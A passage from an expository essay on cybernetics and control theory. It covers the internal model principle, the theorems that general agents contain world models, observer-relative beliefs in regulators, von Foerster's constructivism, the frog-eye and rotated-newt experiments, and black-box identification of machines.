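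An integrator removes it by adding up past errors:

u(next) = u − 0.1y

The heater's output now stops changing only when y = 0, and y stays at 0 only if u = 3. The controller ends up supplying exactly the heat the draught removes, though its designer never specified that amount. If the draught strengthens to 4 degrees, the output rises to 4. If the insulation changes so that deviations fade a little more slowly, the room still settles at its target.

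The integrator is a model in the precise but narrow sense that it is a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. A constant draught w follows the rule w(next) = w, and when the error is zero the integrator follows the same rule, u(next) = u. If the draught rose and fell in a daily cycle, the controller would need a component that can oscillate with the same period. Wonham (2018) recounts how theorists generalized from constant signals to any signal that a linear system, the "exosystem", can generate.

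Francis and Wonham assumed that the controlled system and the exosystem are both linear, with coefficients that don't change over time. They also required the error to shrink to exactly zero, even after small changes in the controlled system's coefficients. Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback from the error and contain a model of the exosystem.

Relaxing these requirements removes the need for a model. A sensor in the draught could signal the heater to add 3 degrees, which would bring the error to zero without an integrator or feedback. But if the heater delivered 10% less heat than its rating, the room would settle 0.6 degrees too cold and nothing would correct it. If an error of 2 degrees is acceptable, the proportional controller with K = 1 is enough.

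People often state the principle as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation written during the Dovetail research fellowship, says "every word needs a footnote" in this statement. The word "environment" is especially misleading, because the integrator models only how the draught behaves over time, not the walls or the heater's power.

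Within its assumptions, the principle sets a limit, since no choice of K will bring the proportional controller's error to zero. A second regulator can remove this limit. Suppose someone checks the room every hour and turns the controller's set-point up slightly if the room is too cold, or down slightly if it is too warm. The set-point accumulates these adjustments, so the person supplies the missing integrator. The principle still holds for the controller and the person together.

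### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The integrator handles one pattern of disturbance and one goal. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random. Richens and colleagues define a "world model" as an estimate of every such P with bounded error.

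A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, an agent must succeed at least 45% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

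The proof recovers P from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with probability P. An experimenter asks the agent to press the button ten times and to bet, through its first action, on whether the lamp will light at most k times or more than k times. If P = 0.3, the lamp has a 38% chance of lighting at most twice and a 65% chance of lighting at most three times. The best possible agent therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 3. The experimenter estimates from this switch that P is 3/10, without looking inside the agent or watching the lamp.

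Each press adds two sub-goals (reaching the button and pressing it, then getting a particular result), and the first action adds one more. A bet on N presses therefore has depth 2N + 1. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only at values of k where the two bets have similar chances. As N grows, this range becomes smaller relative to N, so the estimate improves. Writing P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

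|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The formula also limits what an agent can do if the estimate read off its choices is inaccurate. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 57 (28 presses), the right-hand side is √(0.5/50.4), or 0.0996. If the estimate is wrong by 0.1 or more, the agent can't meet the 10% standard for all goals of depth 57, and must fall short on at least one of the bets. At depth 55 the bound is 0.101, so an error of 0.1 wouldn't rule out meeting the standard. For a much weaker agent, with δ = 0.9, the formula doesn't rule out an error of 0.1 until depth 503.

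Rare events constrain the agent less. If the lamp lights once in a hundred presses, it has about a 75% chance of never lighting in 28 presses, so even a perfect agent will always bet on "at most k", and the experimenter will estimate P as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals do not need to know about unlikely transitions.

An agent whose goals end with its next action needs to know even less. If two buttons can light the lamp, it only has to know which is more likely to do so, and it will press the same one whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals gives no useful bound on any of the probabilities.

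They also tested the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, training them on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed low. This suggests that the method can tolerate some complete failures, although the environment was far smaller than real-world ones.

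Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Their proof establishes this for any agent that meets their definition, however it is trained. But the definition is demanding. The goals in the proof nearly require the agent to report the probabilities outright, so it isn't surprising that it has to know them to do well. The theorem doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has only one goal, or to any other regulator that does only one job well.

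The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. Similarly, people can sometimes control a system without being able to describe how it works. Whether to call this information a model is partly a matter of definition. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

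Knowing the probabilities may not be enough if the environment changes. An agent could know exactly how a barometer reading and the weather vary together without knowing which causes which, and that would be enough until someone tampered with the barometer. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Dealing with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than dealing with new goals.

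The method could also help a second regulator oversee the first. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. The overseer wouldn't need access to the agent's internal workings, but it would need to give the agent many carefully chosen goals, and it would learn only about transitions that the agent's performance depends on.

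### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid learning a model by acting at random if its failure rate is below one half. The experimenter now looks at which bet the agent is more likely to choose. When one bet is much better than the other, an agent with a low failure rate has to favour it, so the experimenter can still estimate where the switch occurs.

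The condition δ < ½ matters because an agent can always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two bets, then playing the chosen bet as well as possible. The agent can do this without knowing anything about P, and its choices reveal nothing about it.

Below that threshold, the error after N presses is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

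where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ). With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 28 presses, this comes to about 0.175, compared with 0.0996 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Bringing the bound below 0.1 takes 68 presses, or a depth of 137. An agent that randomises can therefore satisfy the same standard with a less accurate model, at least as far as these proofs show.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that don't randomise. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of betting on the number of successes. Suppose P = 0.2. The chance of seven failures in a row is 0.8⁷, or 0.21, so a perfect agent will prefer that to a single success. The chance of eight failures in a row is 0.17, so it will prefer the single success. We can infer from those two choices that P lies between about 0.188 and 0.204. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion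 to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents still holds when the agent receives only partial or unreliable observations of the state, and even when every state looks the same. An agent that can't see where it is can still move at random until it reaches the button and presses it. The goals have no deadline, so this works as well as any other method. The only decision that affects the outcome is the first one, between the two bets, and the agent has to know P to make it correctly.

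The theorem's result depends on how the experimenter states the goals. The goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the hidden world. For example, a thermostat whose goal is a reading of 20 degrees can meet it perfectly while the room is at 23. The theorem therefore shows less about regulators with poor sensors than its title suggests. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

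### Regulation with no model in sight

Some systems regulate well with no apparent model of what they regulate. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each rear wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a light on the right makes the left wheel turn faster, and the vehicle steers towards the light. Nothing in the vehicle stores the light's position. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that move an agent sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. He did not build in a model of falling objects. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more generally that the world is its own best model.

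Virgo and colleagues cite Braitenberg's and Beer's systems as apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Braitenberg's vehicle counts against the broader belief that a good regulator must contain something that represents its surroundings. It doesn't contradict Conant and Ashby's theorem itself, since its wheel speeds are a function of the light and would count as a model in the theorem's weak sense. It doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues either, because it pursues only one goal.

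Virgo and colleagues answer with a different theorem. Their agent and environment each have a set of states. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent changes state in response. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable. A *regulating set* is a non-empty set of acceptable combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

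The observer can then say that an agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with x. These beliefs update consistently because each combination in the set leads to another in the set. If the environment starts in a state the agent considers possible, it will end in one that the agent considers possible after its own change of state. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs under which its goal is always satisfied.

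For example, suppose the environment alternates between day and night, and a night-light must be lit at night and dark by day. One lamp has a timer that switches it at every step. Another has a sensor and is lit whenever the latest reading was "night". With either design, a lamp that is lit at night will be dark the next day and lit again the next night, so these two combinations of lamp and environment form a regulating set. The observer can say that a lit lamp believes it is night and a dark lamp believes it is day, even if the lamp has only a timer and no sensor.

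Now suppose that only a dark lamp at night counts as a failure. If the sensor lamp is lit by day, it will still be lit at night, so the observer can add "lit by day" to the regulating set. The observer then interprets a lit sensor lamp as believing only that it is either day or night. Another observer could leave "lit by day" out and still interpret a lit lamp as certain that it is night. Both descriptions are consistent. A third lamp, which is always lit and has no other state, also meets this looser goal.

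| Lamp | What counts as failure | Largest regulating set | Belief attributed to the lit lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Dark at night or lit by day | Lit at night, dark by day | It is night |
| Sensor | Dark at night or lit by day | Lit at night, dark by day | It is night |
| Timer | Dark at night | Lit at night, dark by day | It is night |
| Sensor | Dark at night | Lit at night, dark by day, lit by day | It is day or night |
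| Always lit | Dark at night | Lit at night, lit by day | It is day or night |

The always-lit lamp has what Virgo and colleagues call a trivial model. Its belief is true but never changes and contains no information about the time. Their example is a doorstop, which meets its goal merely by existing. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They expect many systems of interest, including Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents, to fall between the two.

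The definition also doesn't capture whether an agent can recover from failure, which would matter to an engineer. If someone sets the timer lamp wrongly, it will be lit by day and dark at night forever, while the sensor lamp will correct itself at the next step. Under the stricter goal, the two lamps still have the same regulating set and the same beliefs, because a regulating set describes only how an agent remains successful.

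Because the theorem covers every good regulator, it can't show that a regulator will fail for lack of a model. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. The newer proof is limited to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but it allows for agents that can't fully observe their environment. It also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that maintains its body temperature. But the beliefs concern the animal's surroundings, so the theorem doesn't establish that the animal has a model of itself.

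An observer who applies the theorem has to choose where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent's goal is, and which regulating set to use. Virgo and colleagues therefore hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. The agent's behaviour still limits how the observer can describe it. Under the looser goal, an observer can describe a lit sensor lamp as unsure whether it is night, but can't describe the timer lamp that way, because a timer lamp that is lit by day will be dark at night.

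## The observer as part of the system

In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer has to decide where the agent ends, what its goal is and which beliefs to attribute to it. Second-order cybernetics makes that observer part of what it studies. Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, began with a proposition he credited to Humberto Maturana: "Anything said is said by an observer." He thought cyberneticians should therefore ask about the properties of observers as well as those of the things they observe. If he was right, any account of what a regulator can control also depends on the person who gives it.

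### From nerve signals to an invented environment

Von Foerster (1973), in *On Constructing a Reality*, argued that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention". His physiological argument starts with single nerve cells. When pressure on the skin increases, a touch receptor sends pulses more often, but their size stays the same. Brighter light also makes cells behind the retina fire more often, but their pulses do not show that light was the cause. Von Foerster called this the principle of undifferentiated encoding. A nerve cell encodes "how much" stimulation there is at some point on the body, but not "what" caused it. *The Construction of Knowledge* credits the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller with the discovery, and von Foerster with working out what it implies about knowledge.

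If nerve signals don't indicate what caused them, the brain has to work it out. Von Foerster called this computing, by which he meant any operation that transforms or rearranges things, with or without numbers. He gave the example of a network that detects edges, which no single light receptor can do. It has a row of receptors above a row of neurons. Each receptor excites the neuron directly below it through two connections and inhibits each of that neuron's two neighbours through one. In even light, every neuron receives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and stays silent. If an object shades part of the row, the last neuron on the lit side is inhibited by only one receptor, so it receives 2 − 1 = 1 and fires, marking the edge.

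The brain computes on the results of earlier computations, and the body's movements change what the senses receive next. Von Foerster therefore described cognition as a computation that never ends and has no fixed starting point in the world. He also wrote that the nervous system has about a hundred million sensory receptors and ten trillion synapses (junctions between nerve cells), and inferred that we are 100,000 times more receptive to internal changes than to external ones. The arithmetic is correct, but the number of connections doesn't measure how much a signal matters. A thermostat may have hundreds of electronic parts and one sensor, but the sensor still determines when the heater runs.

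The lecture describes two experiments on hearing. In the first, listeners heard a recording of a single word, such as "cogitate", over and over. After 50 to 150 repetitions, the word they heard changed abruptly into another one, and later into others. About 200 people reported 758 alternatives, including "count to ten" and "marmalade". The tape was the same throughout, so the listeners must have supplied the changes. In the second, a cat learned that pressing a lever would open a food box only while a tone of about 1,000 Hz was sounding. Electrodes along the cat's hearing pathway recorded a different pattern of activity once it had understood this. Von Foerster concluded that the cat perceived no tone until it could interpret one. The recordings show that learning changed the cat's neural response to the tone, but they don't establish his conclusion because they don't show what the cat heard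 beforehand.

Von Foerster's best-known example is the blind spot. A reader closes the left eye, looks at an asterisk with the right, and moves the page back and forth. At about 12 to 14 inches, a black spot beside the asterisk disappears, because its image falls where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no receptors. The reader sees no hole in the page. In 1979 he summed this up as "we do not see that we do not see", and called it a second-order deficiency.

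A gap in perception can impair control when it goes unnoticed. Some patients with injuries at the back of the brain, for example, lost a large part of their visual field without noticing. Weeks later they began to lose control of an arm or a leg, although tests found nothing wrong with their motor system. According to von Foerster, the successful treatment was to blindfold them for a month or two, until they relied on the position sensors in their muscles and joints instead of the missing visual cues.

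These examples support a narrower conclusion than his. People don't notice either deficiency in ordinary use, but the reader can find the blind spot by closing one eye and moving the page, and the clinicians found the patients' missing vision with a test. A regulator may fail to notice a gap in one channel and still discover it through a second channel, a deliberate test or another person.

Von Foerster also attacked objectivity, which he defined as the rule that an observer's properties must stay out of the description. He called the rule nonsense, because nobody could describe anything without properties that make description possible. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Undifferentiated Encoding* likewise infers that complete objectivity is impossible, since every observation is partly a function of the observer. Observers do need properties, but it doesn't follow that those properties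 must appear in their descriptions. Two people with different eyesight and different makes of thermometer can agree that a room is at 20 °C, and their agreement is a reason to think the figure isn't a quirk of either of them. Temperature is a much harder case for von Foerster than his own example of obscenity, where a judge's list of obscene features reveals more about the judge than about the paintings.

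### What reaches the frog's brain

Maturana had earlier worked on an experiment that constructivists often cite. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve and from the places where those fibres end in the brain. The researchers put the frog in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere and moved small objects around its inner surface with a magnet held outside. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also used discs, squares and things a frog might eat or flee from, and looked for the feature that made each fibre respond most.

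They found four main kinds of fibre.

| Kind of fibre | What makes it fire | What has little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | A sharp edge that enters its field, even after the edge stops | Switching the general lighting on or off |
| Net convexity | A small dark object, or the corner of a larger one | A straight edge, or a patterned background moving as a whole |
| Moving edge | Any visible edge while it moves | An edge at rest |
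| Net dimming | A fall in brightness, especially a sudden one | A small dark spot at the margin of its field |

All four kinds of fibre kept responding in much the same way when the experimenters dimmed the light about 300-fold. The convexity fibres were the most surprising. They didn't respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. They responded strongly to a fly-sized object moving across the photograph, but not to the same object fixed to the photograph and moving with it. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

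Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues concluded that the frog's inherited wiring has already analysed the image into a few useful features, so the eye doesn't send the brain a copy of the light that falls on it. They called this built-in analysis the "physiological synthetic a priori", adapting Kant's term for knowledge that applies to the world but doesn't come from experience. They limited their interpretation to frogs. In a later note, *Two Remarks on the Visual System of the Frog*, they called their account incomplete because it left out colour and shading.

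The experiment also qualifies the principle of undifferentiated encoding. A pulse in a convexity fibre may look like a pulse in a dimming fibre, but the two kinds of fibre end in different layers of the brain, and each layer contains a map of the retina. Which fibre fires therefore indicates both the kind of pattern and its position. The principle may hold for each cell by itself, but the nerve as a whole carries a good deal of information about what the stimulus is.

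According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at any moving object of about the right size. The contrast fibres from its retina keep firing when an edge is at rest, so at least some information about motionless food reaches the brain, but the frog doesn't use it for feeding. The thermostat's rule also ignores most of what its sensor distinguishes. An experimenter would overestimate what the frog can do by recording only from the nerve, or underestimate what it can sense by watching only its behaviour.

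### Newts with rotated eyes

In the 1940s, the neurobiologist Roger Sperry showed what happens when an animal's wiring is wrong for its situation. Discover's *The Brain Is Made of Its Own Architects* describes how he rotated newts' eyes 180 degrees and, two days later, cut the optic nerves, which newts can regrow. Within a month the animals could see again, but Scientific American's *The Eye and the Brain* reports that such a newt "sees upside down". Weiler (1961), summarising the experiments, reports that the newts saw objects distinctly but reacted in the wrong direction.

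Sperry wanted to know how a severed nerve starts working again. If the fibres reconnected haphazardly and the animal learned to make sense of them, a newt with a rotated eye should have learned to reach the right way. It didn't, so the fibres must have grown back in an orderly way to connections that matched the eye's original position, Weiler explains. Lettvin and colleagues checked this in frogs by cutting the nerve without turning the eye. About three months later, the fibres had returned to their original regions, and the four layers had re-formed without mixing. But the map was coarser. In one frog, each point in the brain now received signals from a patch of retina about 30 degrees across, up from 15.

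In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and his former student, the biologist Francisco Varela, used the rotated-eye experiment to argue that the animal makes no mistake from its own point of view. Stimulating a given place on its retina still produces the same movement as before the operation. Only an observer who sees both the prey and the animal can call the movement a miss.

Suppose a lure appears above, below, in front of or behind the newt, with equal probability. By the variety measures used for the six-hour clock, the rotated eye still carries 2 bits, because each position still produces a different signal. The newt fails because its rule pairs every signal with the opposite movement. More information wouldn't help, but with a corrected rule the newt would succeed every time. In a similar experiment, the animals reacted normally again after the experimenters turned the eye back.

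The newt's structure therefore limits its control by preventing it from changing the rule, even though every missed lure is evidence that the rule is wrong. Maturana and Varela are right that it takes an observer to describe the miss, but a newt that had to feed itself this way would go hungry with or without an observer.

### Structural determinism

Maturana and Varela generalised this view of the newt into the thesis of structural determinism. An outside event can trigger a change in a system, but the system's structure determines what the change will be. For example, if someone presses two buttons with equal force, one may ring a bell and the other light a lamp, because the result depends on how each device is built.

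Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, quotes Maturana's 1978 account of the nervous system. An organism may seem to an observer to act on the meaning of its internal representations of its circumstances. According to Maturana, all that happens is "the structure-determined dynamics of changing relations of relative neuronal activity" in a closed network. Virgo and colleagues similarly treat belief as something an observer attributes to a system.

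Outside events can instruct or inform a structurally determined system, although people sometimes take the thesis to rule this out. The system's structure fixes a response to every possible trigger, and the trigger that occurs selects one of those responses. The regulator in the six-hour clock game is completely determined by its structure, because its rule assigns one response to each reading. With a full sensor, its responses still carry all the information there is about the disturbance. A structurally determined regulator can therefore be perfect, but whether it is depends on its particular structure, which the thesis does not specify.

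### The black box and the non-trivial machine

Ranulph Glanville's *Second Order Cybernetics* extends this argument about a regulator's view of its environment to the people who study regulators. It uses the idea of the black box, a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose mechanism is hidden. If an object stays warm however cold its surroundings become, we might suppose that it contains a heater and a switch. This explanation fits what we have seen so far, but we made it up, and something else may be going on inside. Glanville concluded that the observer constructs the black box. He also took up Ashby's suggestion that all systems may be black boxes, which would mean that nobody ever describes a system from a detached position.

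Glanville applied the same reasoning to control. People say that a thermostat's switch controls the heater, but the heater also makes the switch turn on and off by warming the room. He therefore regarded "controller" and "controlled" as roles that an observer assigns, with each part controlling the other. He set aside the difference in energy between them as a matter of physics, not organisation. But they also differ in organisation. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 changes the temperature at which the room settles, while lighting a fire in the room leaves the dial at 20. Any observer who tries both will find this asymmetry, whichever part they call the controller.

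Von Foerster distinguished trivial from non-trivial machines to address how much an observer can learn about a black box from outside. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A non-trivial machine's output also depends on an internal state, which changes as the machine runs. A lamp with a pull-cord is an example, since the same pull can turn it on or off. Von Foerster traced non-trivial behaviour in animals to the neurons between sensors and muscles, because their current activity can affect their later responses.

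Internal states make the number of possible machines grow very quickly. A machine with four inputs, four outputs and no internal state has one of four outputs for each input, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible machines. With four internal states, there are 16 combinations of input and state, and each has an output and a next state. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 options per combination, or 16¹⁶ machines in total, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Von Foerster concluded that an observer can't work out a non-trivial machine from its behaviour, even though it is fully determined and someone may have built it from a plan.

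One test can rule out many machines, so the large number of possible machines is less of an obstacle than it seems. Suppose the experimenter knows that the machine has at most four states and can always reset it to the same starting state. A result that goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 work on sequential machines shows that if two states of a machine with N states ever lead to different outputs, some sequence of at most N − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. Any two four-state machines can be treated as one eight-state machine with two disconnected halves, so if they ever behave differently after a reset, some sequence of at most seven inputs will reveal it. An experimenter who tries all 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven inputs, resetting the machine before each one, can therefore predict its outputs from then on. At one input a second, this takes about 32 hours, plus the time for resets.

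The experimenter needs both the reset and the limit of four states. Without a reset, an early input might put the machine into a state it can never leave, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the other states. Moore also described machines whose starting state no single experiment can reveal, because testing them changes their state. The limit of four states is an assumption that no finite experiment can confirm, because a machine with enough states could behave exactly like the pull-cord lamp for a thousand pulls and then stop working.

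The number of sequences to try also rises steeply with the number of states. A machine with ten states would require trying every sequence of 19 inputs, about 275 billion in all. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a method that requires far fewer tests for many machines, but it also requires someone to provide a counterexample whenever the learner's model is wrong.

Glanville's view of the black box is partly right. A machine's behaviour doesn't reveal the labels of its internal states or what they are made of, and the observer has to supply the limit on their number. But given that limit and a reset, only one set of predictions fits the machine's behaviour, and an observer who constructs a different set will be proved wrong within seven inputs. A regulator often needs to know much less than this. The integrator in the draughty room, for example, reaches the right amount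 of heat without identifying the room.

### From perception to control

The constructivist argument contains two claims about a regulator's structure, with different consequences for control. The modest claim is that structure determines which differences can affect what the regulator does, and it leads directly to the limit that Ashby's law measures. The frog and the newt provide evidence that real nervous systems work this way, and show some of the places where they lose information. These losses can be useful. Because the frog's fibres respond in much the same way in bright and dim light, the frog can hunt in both without correcting for the difference.

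The more radical claim is that a regulator has no access to a world independent of itself. Ernst von Glasersfeld, who called his position radical constructivism, applied it to control in *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self*. He argued that an organism can learn which of its activities remove its error signals without knowing anything about an outside reality, and that it seems to have no reasonable way of getting such knowledge. Only an observer can relate what the organism does to events in its environment.

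The radical claim that control means only removing one's own error signals describes the integrator well, since it needs nothing but its own error signal. But under that definition, a thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees low would be a complete success, because it fails only in relation to the room's actual temperature. The claim therefore removes the comparison needed to state a limit on control, rather than making the limit tighter.

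Applying Ashby's law means comparing a regulator with its surroundings, which requires information about both. If every observer is confined to their own constructions, nobody can tell whether the regulator falls short of what its surroundings require.

The evidence for the radical claim depends on the same kind of access to the world outside the observer. Lettvin and colleagues knew what the frog's fibres did not respond to because they tracked the objects with a light detector while recording from the fibres. Sperry knew that the newts reached the wrong way because he could see the lure. Von Foerster's argument uses a description of the outside world as a premise when he writes that "out there" we would find no light or colour, only electromagnetic waves, and no heat, only moving molecules. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) quotes Bertrand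 Russell on the same difficulty. Someone who seems to be observing a stone is really, "if physics is to be believed", observing the stone's effects on himself. Russell's claim depends on believing physics, so anyone who concludes from it that physics gives us no knowledge of stones no longer has a reason to accept the claim.

Von Foerster gave one constructivist reply to the charge of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. He described a man in a bowler hat who insists that he is the sole reality, but whose imagined world contains other people much like him who could each make the same claim. Von Foerster proposed rejecting any claim that works for each person separately but fails when two of them meet. For example, the inhabitants of Earth and Venus could each claim to be at the centre of the universe, but they can't both be right. The relation between observers then becomes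 their common reference, which von Foerster summarised as "Reality = Community".

For regulators, this means that the faulty thermostat is wrong relative to people who can compare it with other thermometers. No observer needs to stand outside every point of view. Such comparisons are enough for engineering, and they restore the standard needed to say that a regulator's control is limited. But agreement among observers protects against an error only if their instruments have different faults. If all their thermometers read three degrees low, they would agree that a 23-degree room was at 20.

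In a later lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) held instead that no evidence or logic can settle the questions "Am I apart from the universe?" and "Am I part of the universe?" In his view, each of us is free to choose an answer and is responsible for that choice. This protects his position from refutation, but it also means that he can't offer the frog's retina as evidence for it. An engineer who sees herself as discovering an independent world makes no mistake by his standard, and Ashby's law still applies to her designs.

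Von Glasersfeld's comparison of knowledge to a key is more useful here. Keys of many shapes may open the same lock, so a key that works shows only that it fits, not what the lock looks like inside. Heylighen and Joslyn make a related point, that the outside world can show which predictions fail. But a key that doesn't turn also gives information about the lock, and a series of failures can rule out most of the possibilities, as it does with the four-state machine. On this view, a regulator has indirect and incomplete access to its environment, which is close to the modest claim and allows for a measurable limit.

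Ashby suspected that all human observers might share a cognitive limit. In a 1955 journal entry, he wrote that he had to think with a mammalian brain and was therefore likely to find in the world "only what it lets me find". Nobody could measure such a limit without a different kind of brain for comparison. Still, people have discovered radio waves, ultraviolet light and many other things that their senses don't register, so what they can find out or control isn't limited to what they can sense.

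### Who counts as an observer

Ashby's journal entry appears in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Cybernetics Paradigm* (2022), by another cybernetician, Mick Ashby. Mick Ashby objects that von Foerster never specified what his observer was for, so "the cybernetics of observing systems" could mean the cybernetics of any activity that involves observation. He thinks it is more informative to call someone who observes a system in order to model it a modeller, and someone who checks whether it breaks the law an auditor. He suspects that the vagueness led cyberneticians to picture every observer as an intelligent being like themselves, and drew them from science towards philosophy.

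In Mick Ashby's alternative, an observer is one of five parts of a regulator, along with a purpose, a model, a decision-making component and a channel for acting. The observer only collects data, and the model's inputs determine which data it must collect. Ashby compares it to a keyboard attached to a computer. He then builds higher orders of regulation from the same parts.

Leydesdorff, although sympathetic to systems theory, similarly complains that theorists have used "observer" to mean quite different things. In Maturana's work, an observer arises from a biological process, when patterns of nervous activity begin to act on one another within shared behaviour. In von Foerster's, Leydesdorff argues, the observer is an assumption about knowledge. The mathematician George Spencer Brown treated the observer as identical in form to the first distinction anyone draws. A conclusion about one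 of these needn't hold for the others. For sociology, Leydesdorff proposes treating second-order observations as expectations that researchers can test against what they find.

Von Foerster's defenders can answer part of the charge from his 1979 lecture. He described an observer as someone able to make descriptions, and he endorsed the cybernetician Gordon Pask's distinction between a first-order observer, who specifies the system's purpose, and a second-order observer, who specifies his own. Von Foerster's observer therefore has a purpose, and stating it is part of the method. But von Foerster gave no procedure for determining an observer's purpose or for checking whether a stated purpose is the real one.

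Elshatlawy and colleagues formally define a minimal observer by its internal states, its possible inputs and outputs, its rules for changing state and choosing outputs, and a boundary between inside and outside. Its outputs must also affect its later inputs. A thermostat qualifies, with the states "on" and "off", the inputs "cold" and "hot", and the outputs "heater on" and "heater off". An electron doesn't, because it has no internal mechanism that updates in response to inputs.

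This definition is precise enough to exclude some things, but it doesn't capture von Foerster's observer, who must be able to describe what he sees. It is also circular, because it requires an observer to have a boundary, while Elshatlawy and colleagues hold that there is no clear distinction between inside and outside without observers. A constructivist may welcome this circularity, but anyone who wants to use the definition to find the observers in a new system will have to draw the boundaries first.

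Mick Ashby's scheme has a similar gap, because none of its five parts explains where a simple regulator's purpose comes from. A thermostat's purpose comes from whoever decided that the room should be at 20 °C, so a critic who wants to know whether that temperature was sensible has to study that person as well as the thermostat. He lets the purpose determine how detailed the regulator's model should be, and points out that a neurologist needs a more detailed model of a pig's brain than a butcher does. He justifies the model by citing Conant and Ashby's theorem, which doesn't prove that every effective regulator needs one.

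## First-order and second-order regulation

Mick Ashby builds his higher orders of regulation by having one regulator act on another. Engineers and many recent writers on AI call a regulator second-order if it regulates another regulator, usually by changing the other's rule. Von Foerster instead called an account of a system second-order if it includes the observer who gives it. Writers use the name "second-order cybernetics" for both ideas.

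In an interview that accompanies his 1991 lecture, von Foerster explained the orders as degrees of reflection. At order zero, people simply act. At the first order, they ask how and why they act, which leads to concepts such as feedback and purpose. At the second order, they reflect on those concepts too. For example, they might ask why anyone uses the notion of purpose and how it influences that person's explanations.

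Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, uses "second-order" in the engineers' sense. He imagines a machine that prints whatever symbol is in its register, and a second machine that can rewrite the register. He says the arrangement enters "the domain of second-order cybernetics" if a programmer or a third machine can rewrite the second machine. He defines the term by levels of control and doesn't mention anyone who describes them.

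A system can be second-order in one sense without being second-order in the other. Suppose a device beside the thermostat halves the heater's power whenever the room has overshot its target all day. An engineer can describe this second-order regulation completely without mentioning herself. If the device is removed and she writes a report on the plain thermostat that covers her own part in it, the report is second-order cybernetics even though nothing regulates the thermostat. She might explain that she chose 20 °C because she sits at a desk, and that she left out humidity because she had no instrument for it.

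Both senses can also apply to the same case. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) describes an observer that has to control a small black box whose structure varies. The observer does this by repeatedly rebuilding its own function from the results of its interactions with the box.

### Ultrastability and the homeostat

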